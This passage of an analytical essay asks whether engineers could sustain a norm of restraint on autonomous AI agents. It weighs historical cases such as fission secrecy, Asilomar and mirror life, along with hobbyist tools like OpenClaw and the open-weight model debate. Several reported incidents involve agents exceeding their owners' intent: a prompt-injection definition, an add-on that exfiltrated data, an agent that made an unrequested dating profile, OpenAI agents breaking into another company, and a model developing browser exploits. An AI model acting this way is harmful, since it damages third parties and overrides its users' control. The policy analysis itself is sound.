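The historian Spencer Weart reconstructs both attempts from letters, cables and interviews in *Scientists with a secret* (1976). Early in 1939, the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard feared that splitting uranium could start a chain reaction, with neutrons from each split nucleus splitting others, and that governments would use it to build bombs. He asked Enrico Fermi of Columbia University to keep the research secret, but Fermi dismissed the request.

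By mid-March both men's experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons. Fermi still thought scientists had a duty to publish, but he agreed to do what most of his colleagues wanted. The Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* and asked it to delay printing them. They gave up less this way, because the submission date would prove who had made the discovery first.

Supporters of secrecy soon won over leading British physicists, Niels Bohr and a rival group in Washington. The main holdout was Frédéric Joliot's team in Paris, which had already published its own finding that fission releases neutrons. The team had several reasons to refuse:

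- Joliot believed in open exchange among scientists.
- If others published first, the team might lose credit, and with it the money to develop nuclear power.
- A bomb seemed many years away, and privately circulated papers would probably reach Germany anyway.
- The team could hardly believe that everyone would obey a pact which, as far as they knew, only two refugees were promoting.

A news release had also wrongly reported that the Washington group made the French discovery first. Szilard cabled to correct this, but Joliot answered that his opinion was "to publish now", and the Columbia physicists gave up. On 22 April the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each fission releases. Scientists in Britain and Germany read it and alerted their governments.

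Joliot refused partly because he underestimated how willing the others were to cooperate; most of them had agreed. Weart thinks Joliot might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi or Bohr had written to him. Also, nobody could punish him for publishing. Szilard argued that if the Columbia researchers withheld their results anyway, Joliot would have to agree, since they would know his results without sharing theirs, but Fermi was not convinced.

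In June 1940 Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin, acting on his own initiative as chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee, asked journal editors to send him papers on fission. His committee cleared harmless papers for publication and circulated sensitive ones to a few physicists, promising to publish them later with their original dates. Within weeks it controlled all American publication on fission, without help from the government. Leo Szilard had suggested paying young physicists extra for not publishing, because they had not yet made a name for themselves.

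The number of capable physicists had barely changed since 1939. But German troops were overrunning France, and journals could now refuse to print a paper, so a physicist could no longer break the secrecy just by submitting one. The secrecy may have had a large effect. At Columbia's request, Fermi had kept quiet about his finding that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists wrongly concluded that carbon was unsuitable and relied on deuterium, which they never got enough of.

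The government took over the secrecy when it set up its bomb project and kept it up until 1945. But the physicists held back only their papers, and many went on to build the bomb. The case therefore shows that scientists can keep a method from a rival, as AI labs now do, but not that they can refrain from using it themselves.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy it in bacteria. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics, and the other would put DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause tumours, into bacteria. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the method, so the pause would also restrict their own work.

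The moratorium lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most experiments, with stricter physical and biological containment for riskier ones. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued binding guidelines for its grant-holders in June 1976. Congress considered legislation but passed none, so enforcement depended on the NIH's power to withdraw funding.

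NIH used this power against Martin Cline, a doctor at the University of California, Los Angeles, who treated two patients abroad with recombinant DNA in 1980 without the required approval. He lost grants and his position as head of a division. Few others had much reason to cheat. Scientists were rewarded for publishing, which would have revealed a breach, and the biotechnology industry hardly existed when its first well-known company, Genentech, opened in 1976. The moratorium delayed researchers who obeyed it by a few months, but it delayed their competitors as well.

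### Heritable gene editing

Biologists largely agree that nobody should yet start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo, because the child would pass any mistakes to their own descendants. The organisers of an international summit called doing so irresponsible in 2015. In November 2018 He Jiankui, a researcher in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third child with edited genes was born the following year.

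Several foreign scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans or of the pregnancy, but none made it public. The story broke when a journalist at MIT Technology Review found the trial in a Chinese registry. Punishment then came quickly. His university dismissed him, and in December 2019 a court sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of three million yuan for practising medicine illegally. China had forbidden pregnancies from gene-edited embryos in 2003, but its rules carried no specific criminal penalty until 2021.

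Other countries already had laws. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found policies on embryo editing in 96 countries, 75 of which prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. These laws help explain why the norm has mostly held, even though many laboratories could break it with the help of a fertility clinic. Low demand is another reason, since parents at risk of passing on a genetic disease can usually have embryos tested and choose a healthy one. But in 2025 at least two American start-ups announced that they would do research towards heritable editing, so the norm may soon face commercial pressure.

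### Doctors and executions

The American Medical Association has told doctors since 1980 not to take part in executions. Most American executions use lethal injection, which requires someone to find a vein and give drugs in the right order. A doctor who declines gives up very little, because the work is rare.

Even so, the norm is weaker than the AMA's position suggests. Farber and colleagues surveyed 413 doctors for *Physicians' Willingness to Participate in the Process of Lethal Injection for Capital Punishment* (2001). They found that 41 per cent said they would do at least one of the things the AMA forbids, and only 3 per cent knew of any guidelines. A state needs very few willing doctors. If it had 20,000 doctors and only one in a thousand were willing, it would have 20 to choose from.

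The profession also struggles to identify and punish those who take part in executions. Many states keep the names of execution teams secret. When North Carolina's medical board threatened to discipline participants in 2007, the prison authorities sued, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the board had gone beyond its powers. The American Board of Anesthesiology announced in 2010 that it would withdraw certification from members who took part, but it can do this only if it learns who they are.

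Medical specialists have stopped executions by refusing to take part when a court required their presence. In 2006 a federal judge told California to have an anaesthesiologist monitor Michael Morales's execution or to change its drugs. Two anaesthesiologists agreed to attend but withdrew hours beforehand, when they learned that they might have to intervene. California called off the execution and has not executed anyone since, though later lawsuits and a governor's moratorium are also responsible.

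Other states carried out lethal injections without doctors. In *Baze v. Rees* (2008), the US Supreme Court upheld Kentucky's procedure, in which a phlebotomist and an emergency medical technician insert the needles. When drug companies refused to supply their products, states changed drugs or ordered from small pharmacies. In 2024 Alabama began using nitrogen gas, which does not require inserting a needle. An employer whose engineers refuse to write an agent could similarly give the job to less qualified staff with AI coding tools.

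### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules come in only one of two mirror-image forms. Scientists could in principle build a bacterium from the opposite forms. Immune systems and the viruses that prey on bacteria both recognise molecules partly by shape, so a mirror bacterium might infect many species and spread with little to stop it.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* against creating mirror organisms. They asked funders to refuse support and researchers to pause, according to the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025). Some of the 38 gave up their own plans. Rahul Matthan, a technology lawyer, notes in Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* that the lead author, Kate Adamala, had been one of four principal investigators on a major American grant for mirror-cell research.

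Two of the 38 wrote for Think Global Health in 2025 that, to the best of their team's knowledge, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. Matthan also reports that the moratorium has held. But Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) note in *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* that some laboratories have stated the goal of building a living mirror cell, and warn that some scientists may pursue it despite the risks. They also expect few reliable warning signs before somebody succeeds.

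Researchers have given up little so far through this restraint. They may still make individual mirror molecules, which could become useful drugs, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that mirror bacteria themselves seem to lack substantial benefits. Nobody can yet build such a bacterium, and the 38 scientists thought it would take at least a decade. The temptation may grow, however, because further progress could make mirror life cheaper and easier to create, according to a UN advisory board's March 2026 finding quoted by BBC Science Focus. Some researchers consider it imprudent to call for a moratorium before anyone has shown that mirror life is feasible or dangerous (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

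The United States Government's *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Researchers must declare in writing whether a proposal involves prohibited work, and those who fail to report such work can lose their funding and be barred from new funding for up to five years. Reviewers may audit up to a quarter of the declarations that report no prohibited work each year. At the maximum rate, a laboratory that made one false declaration a year would have about a 42 per cent chance of escaping an audit for three years (0.75³).

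The policy does not ban privately funded work, and its authors say a ban would take further legislation. As of September 2026, no government had passed a law against mirror-life research, according to the Chinese report *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (Huxiu, 2026). *Danger in the mirror*, in The Biologist, reports that Britain's main public research funder has only added the subject to its guidance on research that people might misuse, although a UNESCO committee recommended a global moratorium.

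### Conditions for lasting restraint

Five conditions recur in these cases. Restraint is more likely to last if few people can do the work, if others can see a breach, if a funder or board can punish it, if complying means giving up little profit, and if law soon supports the norm. The table applies these conditions to each case and to autonomous agents.

| Case | Few capable people | Visible breaches | Someone can punish | Little forgone profit | Law soon | Result |
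|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fission papers, 1939 | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Failed within weeks |
| Fission papers, 1940 | Yes | Yes | Yes, journals | Partly | Yes | Held through the war |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | Mostly | Yes, funders | Yes | Funders' rules | Held until guidelines replaced it |
| Heritable gene editing | No | Partly | Yes, courts and universities | Mostly | Yes | Three known births |
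| Executions | No | No | Barely | Yes | No, courts favoured the states | Executions continued |
| Mirror life | Yes | Uncertain | Partly, funders | Yes | Partly | Held, but nobody could build it yet |
| Autonomous agents | No | Partly | Barely | No | Not yet | |

Six results are too few to show which condition matters most, and the conditions tend to occur together. But the two fission attempts involved much the same people and discoveries, so their different outcomes probably came from the war and from Breit's control over journals. The gene editing case suggests that a norm can last even when many people are able to break it, if the law punishes breaches. The executions case suggests that low profit isn't enough to sustain restraint when a government wants the work done and can find substitutes.

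The number of people who can develop agents makes a norm of restraint harder to maintain. Thousands work at the frontier labs alone, and start-ups can build agents on other companies' models. A norm about training the most powerful models would need to cover fewer people, because few companies can afford the computing power.

Outsiders can see some breaches. The public learned about OpenAI's agents in July because the agents broke into another company, but an agent that works for days inside a lab without anyone's approval leaves no such public trace. Anthropic's embedded evaluators could help, but none of the commitments they check limits autonomy itself.

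An engineer needs no licence to build an unsupervised agent, and no professional body can punish her for it. Conferences almost never reject papers on ethical grounds. Investors and customers fund her work, and they mostly reward her for building such agents. Anthropic sells its models largely for agentic work and coding, so holding back would mean forgoing enormous profit. California's SB 53 doesn't limit how much an agent may do without approval, and Amodei's speed limit is still a proposal.

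Matthan draws a different list of conditions from mirror life alone. He thinks the pause held because no commercial money had arrived, the community was small, no state had staked its position on winning, the field agreed that the harm would be uncontainable, and the pioneers could be persuaded to stop. He concludes that AI meets none of these conditions. That now seems slightly too harsh on the last point, because several of Anthropic's founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed "Pacing the Frontier", and Anthropic has since delayed training a model. But Berg's colleagues postponed their own experiments immediately, whereas the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" mostly kept working.

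### Valuable technologies that societies forgo

Grace argues that restraint is much more common than people think. She lists valuable technologies that concerns about safety or ethics have slowed, including nuclear power, fracking, genetically modified food, human cloning, geoengineering and much medical research. She notes that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She also observes that countries with very different cultures have often ended up equally cautious without negotiating an agreement.

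Grace thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, yet nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though infections were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year. If people can neglect something as valuable as penicillin for a decade, she suggests, nothing forces them to build dangerous AI.

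Critics can answer that most of her cases offered less profit or military advantage than AI does. Human cloning has few obvious customers, and no army needs it. Few people saw penicillin's value at first, while AI companies are already spending vast sums on computing. Where the stakes were high, restraint was usually partial. France banned fracking, but the United States used it to become the world's largest oil producer. Nine countries have nuclear weapons despite a treaty and international inspections.

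A game in Grace's essay helps show how much the size of the prize matters. Each of two players can spend 1 to build a dangerous technology. If only one builds, that player takes 10 from the other. But if anyone builds, there is a chance p of a disaster in which both players lose 10 instead. If your opponent holds back, building brings you 10(1 − p) − 10p − 1, or 9 − 20p, on average, while holding back brings you nothing. Holding back is therefore better if p is above 45 per cent. Grace sets p at 50 per cent, where each player does best by copying the other.

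If the prize is 2 instead of 10, building brings 1 − 12p, and holding back is better once p is above about 8 per cent. If the prize is less than 1, as it may be for mirror life, building brings a loss even if it is perfectly safe. The median AI researcher in the 2024 survey put the chance of extinction or a similar catastrophe at 10 per cent. In this game, that is enough for restraint when the prize is 2 but far from enough when it is 10. Grace stresses that such numbers are made up, but they show why researchers could agree about a danger and still give up only the less profitable technologies.

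Drug regulation is her best answer to the objection. Companies routinely wait years to sell medicines that could earn them billions, because regulators won't approve a drug without trials. But the law imposes this restraint, and Asilomar is the only case on her list in which she describes researchers organising a moratorium themselves. Her cases make it more plausible that governments could slow agent development than that engineers could do so alone.

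Engineers might have more success with a norm against a kind of autonomy that few customers pay for. The scientists who met in Beijing in 2024 opposed AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. A company gives up little by forbidding its agents to copy themselves onto other people's computers, so a norm against such copying resembles the one against mirror life. Self-improvement is a much harder case because the leading labs are competing to automate their own research.

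## Open-source and hobbyist agent builders

Restraint in other professions was easier to maintain when few people could do the work or when someone could punish violators. Almost anyone who can use a command line can build an autonomous agent at home, and nobody can fire them for it. Hobbyists and open-source developers are therefore the hardest test of coverage, the premise that the work does not move to people not bound by the norm.

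### How one person builds an agent

An agent needs a model, some tools, a memory and a short program to connect them. Suppose a freelance translator wants an agent to chase her unpaid invoices. Her program runs a loop:

1. It sends the model the goal, a list of tools and a record of what has happened so far.
2. The model replies with a request to use a tool, such as searching her email for unpaid invoices.
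3. The program runs the tool and adds the result to the record.
4. It sends the longer record back to the model, and continues until the model reports that it has finished or the budget runs out.

The model retains nothing between requests, so the program also saves notes in a file and includes them in later requests. If the translator wants to approve each email, she adds a line or two of code that makes the program wait for her to press a key. Deleting those lines makes the agent more autonomous. If she also gives it access to a command line, it can write and run its own code, which on a plain reading puts it at the top of Mitchell and colleagues' scale.

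Even professional testers use loops this simple. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, notes that standard comparisons of coding ability give a model only a command line, a loop and a fixed budget. Companies' own coding agents include much more software, and developers train models to work inside it, so the same model probably performs worse in a home-made loop.

The translator doesn't need an employer, a licence or a publication to build her agent. She pays for access to a company's model or downloads an open-weight one. Sharma's licensing scheme would exempt open-source contributors, and conferences can't reject her software because she doesn't submit it to them. She also has no colleagues who could make the project fail by refusing to work on it. But she gives up only a weekend project by not building the agent, so persuading any one hobbyist may be easier than persuading an engineer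 with millions in stock.

### From Auto-GPT to OpenClaw

Toran Bruce Richards, a game developer, published Auto-GPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user typed in a goal, and the program had GPT-4 break it into smaller tasks and work through them with tools such as web browsing. Within about a month the project had more than 100,000 stars (roughly, bookmarks) on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Around the same time, Yohei Nakajima, a venture capitalist who had never worked as a developer, released BabyAGI. Its roughly 140 lines of code kept a list of tasks, did the first one, added new tasks based on the result and reordered the list.

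Neither worked very well. Auto-GPT often repeated the same steps or pursued a mistaken idea, while each request to GPT-4 added to the user's bill. One user told a version called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It looked up nuclear weapons and posted some threatening tweets. It failed because of GPT-4's limits. No norm had stopped the user from giving it about as objectionable a goal as anyone could choose.

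Richards' company raised $12 million in October 2023 and turned Auto-GPT into a platform for building agents. Nakajima archived BabyAGI in 2024 and moved on to an experimental agent that builds its own functions.

Models were much better by November 2025, when Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, published the first version of OpenClaw. It runs continuously on the user's computer, takes instructions through apps such as WhatsApp, and can manage email and control a web browser. After two months it had over 114,000 GitHub stars, according to the programmer Simon Willison, and Fortune (2026) reported more than 145,000 by early February. Fortune called that a record, but it can only have been a record for speed, because a few older projects had more stars. The count reached 247,000 on 2 March. Stars don't show how many people run the software or how many let it act without approval.

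OpenClaw needs access to people's accounts to be useful, and that access also makes it dangerous. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in an email or web page and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Security researchers at Cisco tested a third-party add-on for OpenClaw and found that it secretly sent data elsewhere. Jack Luo, a computer science student, told his agent to explore sites for agents and later discovered that it had made him a dating profile and was screening matches.

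On 28 January 2026 the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook, a forum where only AI agents were supposed to post. He said an AI assistant had built it and he had not written a line of its code. Agents seemed to be discussing consciousness and writing manifestos, and Elon Musk saw the early stages of the singularity. *Hacking Moltbook*, a report by the security company Wiz, found that anyone could read and change all of the site's data, including 1.5 million access tokens for agents and 35,000 email addresses. It also found only 17,000 people behind the 1.5 million agents, or about 88 agents each. The site could not check whether a poster was an AI, and Wiz's Gal Nagli, quoted in Fortune, described Moltbook as "largely humans operating fleets of bots." Moltbook is therefore poor evidence of what agents do when left alone, but it shows that a person can set up infrastructure for over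 a million of them without programming or securing it.

Large companies soon took on both the people and the ideas. In February Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI, and OpenClaw went to a foundation that OpenAI promised to support (Mijares Torres, 2026, *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*). Meta bought Moltbook in March. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was testing a product based on it.

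If a company's engineers refused to build an assistant that acts continuously without approval, the company could adapt free software that an outsider had already written, or hire the outsider. OpenClaw's licence lets anyone adapt its code. By March, tens of thousands of people had made their own copies, so Steinberger could not have withdrawn the software even if he had changed his mind.

### When any one builder can go ahead

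In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two European rabbits for hunting. Many other people could have done so but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and ruined large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the case to illustrate how the least cautious member of a group decides for everyone when each member can act alone. The group then acts too often, even if all its members are unbiased and want the best for everyone.

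Suppose an agent would do harm, with a true value of −1, and each builder's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. One builder has a 16 per cent chance of mistakenly thinking the agent would do good. With five builders, the chance that at least one makes this mistake is 58 per cent.

If each of N builders has an independent chance p of going ahead, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 100 able builders and a 1 per cent chance each, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

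| Situation | Chance that someone goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 100 builders, 1% chance each | 63% |
| A norm halves each builder's chance | 39% |
| A norm stops 90 of the 100 completely | 10% |
| 1,000 builders, 1% chance each | More than 99.9% |

A norm can greatly reduce the chance that anyone builds an agent when few people are able to build it. But if 1,000 people could build it and each decided independently, the norm would have to reduce each person's chance of doing so to about one in 9,500 to keep the chance that at least one does below 10 per cent. AI coding tools are also increasing the number of people who can build agents, as Schlicht's forum showed.

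The 63 per cent figure depends on builders deciding independently. If all 100 always reached the same judgement, the chance would be only 1 per cent. Real builders are somewhere in between, because they follow the same news and admire the same projects. The harm one person can do alone also matters. One extra agent that deletes a few emails hardly defeats a norm, but a single release of a dangerous model's weights can't be undone.

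Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should be less ready to act than their own judgement suggests. A builder can ask how good her idea is likely to be if she is the only one in favour. In one version of their model, she should go ahead only if she puts the value above 0.54 when she knows that one other person could act, or above 1 when she knows that three others could. Alternatively, she can imagine a vote among everyone able to act and follow the result she expects. Hobbyists who have never met can use either method because neither requires contacting the others.

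But an imaginary vote would probably not have stopped OpenClaw, since most people able to build such an agent would probably have voted for it. The curse applies better to agents that nearly all builders oppose, such as one that copies itself onto strangers' computers. Bostrom and colleagues mention a case for also counting the votes of people an initiative affects. People who receive an agent's emails might well vote differently from the people who run it.

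The post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* objects that people who acted alone have often done good, and points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Their example is Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. The objection also applies to AI, because a rule against acting alone would discourage a whistleblower at a lab as well as a reckless hobbyist.

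### The models hobbyists depend on

A hobbyist's agent is only as capable as the model it runs on. If that model is Claude or GPT, the company can close the hobbyist's account. Nobody can cut off a hobbyist running an open-weight model this way, but those models are less capable. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. The gap was 8 points on its capabilities index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In October 2025 it had measured a three-month lag.

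The gap is wider for cyber capabilities, which determine how much damage an agent can do to other people's systems. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, performed about as well as a closed model released four months earlier on narrow tasks and one released seven months earlier on longer attacks. Earlier open models had lagged by six to ten months.

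| Measured by | Date | What the tests covered | Lag of open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Cyber tasks | 6 to 7 months |

These tests differ too much to show a trend. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks at its release, but judged it significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Hobbyists who run everything at home are further behind, because the largest open-weight models need rented servers. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card took up to a year to match the frontier.

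How much a lag matters depends on the agent's job. An agent that chases unpaid invoices doesn't need the newest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the open-weight models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. A norm at the frontier labs could therefore keep hobbyists from the most capable agents for some months, but not from agents that are already useful enough to sell or misuse.

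### If the leading labs hold back

Suppose all leading closed labs stop improving their models for a year, and open developers start four months behind. The models hobbyists can use at the end of the year depend on how those developers make progress.

If hobbyists can advance entirely on their own, they catch up four months after the labs stop, and by the end of the year they are eight months' progress ahead. If they can only copy, they catch up and then have nothing left to copy, so the labs' restraint holds them back too. If they can advance at half their usual speed without a leader, they end the year four months' progress ahead. In general, T months after the labs stop, hobbyists are s × (T − 4) months' progress ahead, where T is at least 4 and s is their speed without a leader as a fraction of their usual speed.

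Nobody outside these companies knows s. One way to copy is distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's output. Anthropic has called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", which suggests that it thinks copying matters a great deal. But Anthropic also has a commercial reason to want a crackdown, because it loses business to the copies.

Computing power gives a less partial clue. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150. Moonshot used about an eleventh of the computing power that Epoch AI attributes to GPT-5, although the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Distillation or better training methods could explain the similar score despite less computing power, and probably both contributed. The pauses of 2026 can't settle the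 question either, because they lasted only weeks and never covered all the leading labs.

The economist Christian Catalini objected to "Pacing the Frontier", the lab employees' request for tools to slow automated AI development. The Next Web quotes him asking, "If the US labs pace themselves, why would China wait?" If Chinese developers mostly copy US models, they would have to wait. A crackdown on distillation would widen the gap at first, but it might also give those developers more reason to learn to advance on their own, and a later pause by the leading labs would then restrain them less.

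Because hobbyists depend on models that others train, a norm could also slow their work without reaching every hobbyist. Far fewer people train strong open-weight models than build agents with them, and many of these model developers work for a few Chinese companies, including Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba. If model developers refused to release more capable models, hobbyists' agents would improve much more slowly. Hobbyists would still have every model already released, and any gains they could get from better tools and memory. Model developers are also employees, so the problems of pay, replacement and unequal legal protection apply to them.

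### Rules in open-source communities

Few norms in open-source communities limit what people may build. Some maintainers bar autonomous agents from contributing to their projects. Because maintainers decide what goes into a project, they can enforce this rule fairly well when they recognise an agent's work, but often they can't tell whether an agent wrote a piece of code. The rule protects maintainers' time and the quality of their software, and an agent's owner can follow it while running the agent everywhere else.

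OpenClaw's community has relied mostly on warnings. One maintainer wrote that the project was "far too dangerous" for people who couldn't use a command line. In August the project's foundation released version 2.0, which is easier for those people to install and use. The release did little to protect them, because the sandbox that isolates untrusted code is still off by default.

Some model licences restrict use. The licence for the original Stable Diffusion image generator, for example, forbids fully automated decisions that harm someone's legal rights. But Epoch AI lists most of the strongest open-weight models in its data, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, as unrestricted. It lists Kimi K2 Thinking as restricted, but the main extra condition in that licence is that very large commercial users display the model's name. A developer who did forbid unsupervised agents would struggle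 to detect a breach on someone's home computer. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* explains that users can also easily bypass technical safeguards, because nobody controls access.

Hosting platforms have more power, because they can remove a model or program from where most people look for it. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a model on posts from the forum 4chan and let it post there. Hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning him, and Hugging Face, which hosted the model, disabled downloads. The profession had enforced a norm against a hobbyist, but only after he released the model, and people who already had it could keep it. The researchers were also reacting to a bot that posted abuse, and they would be unlikely to unite against an agent that sends reminders about unpaid invoices without asking its owner.

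Governments have begun to set rules too. In March 2026, Chinese authorities restricted the use of OpenClaw at banks and state agencies because of its security risks, while some local governments promised to support an industry around it.

### The case for open models

Many companies argue that publishing models makes AI safer. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that their letter "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", dated 24 July 2026, had 235 signatories, including Nvidia, Amazon and the Linux Foundation. Microsoft led the effort, and OpenAI signed later. The signatories argue that outsiders can't detect every failure in a closed model, and that relying on a few providers creates single points of failure. They say more people can find a model's weaknesses and develop safeguards if anyone can examine it. They also defend distillation as a normal technique and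 ask policymakers not to confuse it with theft.

Anthropic did not sign. Three days later it published a reply in which Amodei warned that authoritarian governments might build more powerful models than the United States and that people might misuse models for cyberattacks or biological attacks. Anthropic added that it had never advocated banning open-weight models.

OpenAI endorsed both this letter and "Pacing the Frontier". The two are compatible if frontier labs slow down and open developers only copy them, since older models would remain available for study. They conflict if open developers can overtake those labs.

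The best example for the letter's supporters comes from the July attack on Hugging Face. The company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit, calls this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. He says a hospital can't change its tactics in a week, as a ransomware gang can.

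Later evidence gives Papadatos some support. When developers fix a security flaw in the Firefox browser, the corrected code can become public before users receive the update. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM 5.3 could use such fixes to develop attacks on people who hadn't yet updated. The model produced working attacks on six releases at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers could shorten the delay, and they can run the same model to see how urgent that is, but an attacker needs only one user who hasn't updated. Defenders with access to closed models do have several months to prepare before open models catch up.

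The signatories' argument is about who may examine and run a model, not how much an agent may do without approval. A developer could publish a model's weights along with agent software that requires approval before every payment, but users could delete that requirement from the code. A company with a closed model can at least refuse to serve an agent it catches acting without approval. However, OpenAI and Anthropic mostly use their control over access to stop misuse, and both sell agents that work unsupervised for long periods.
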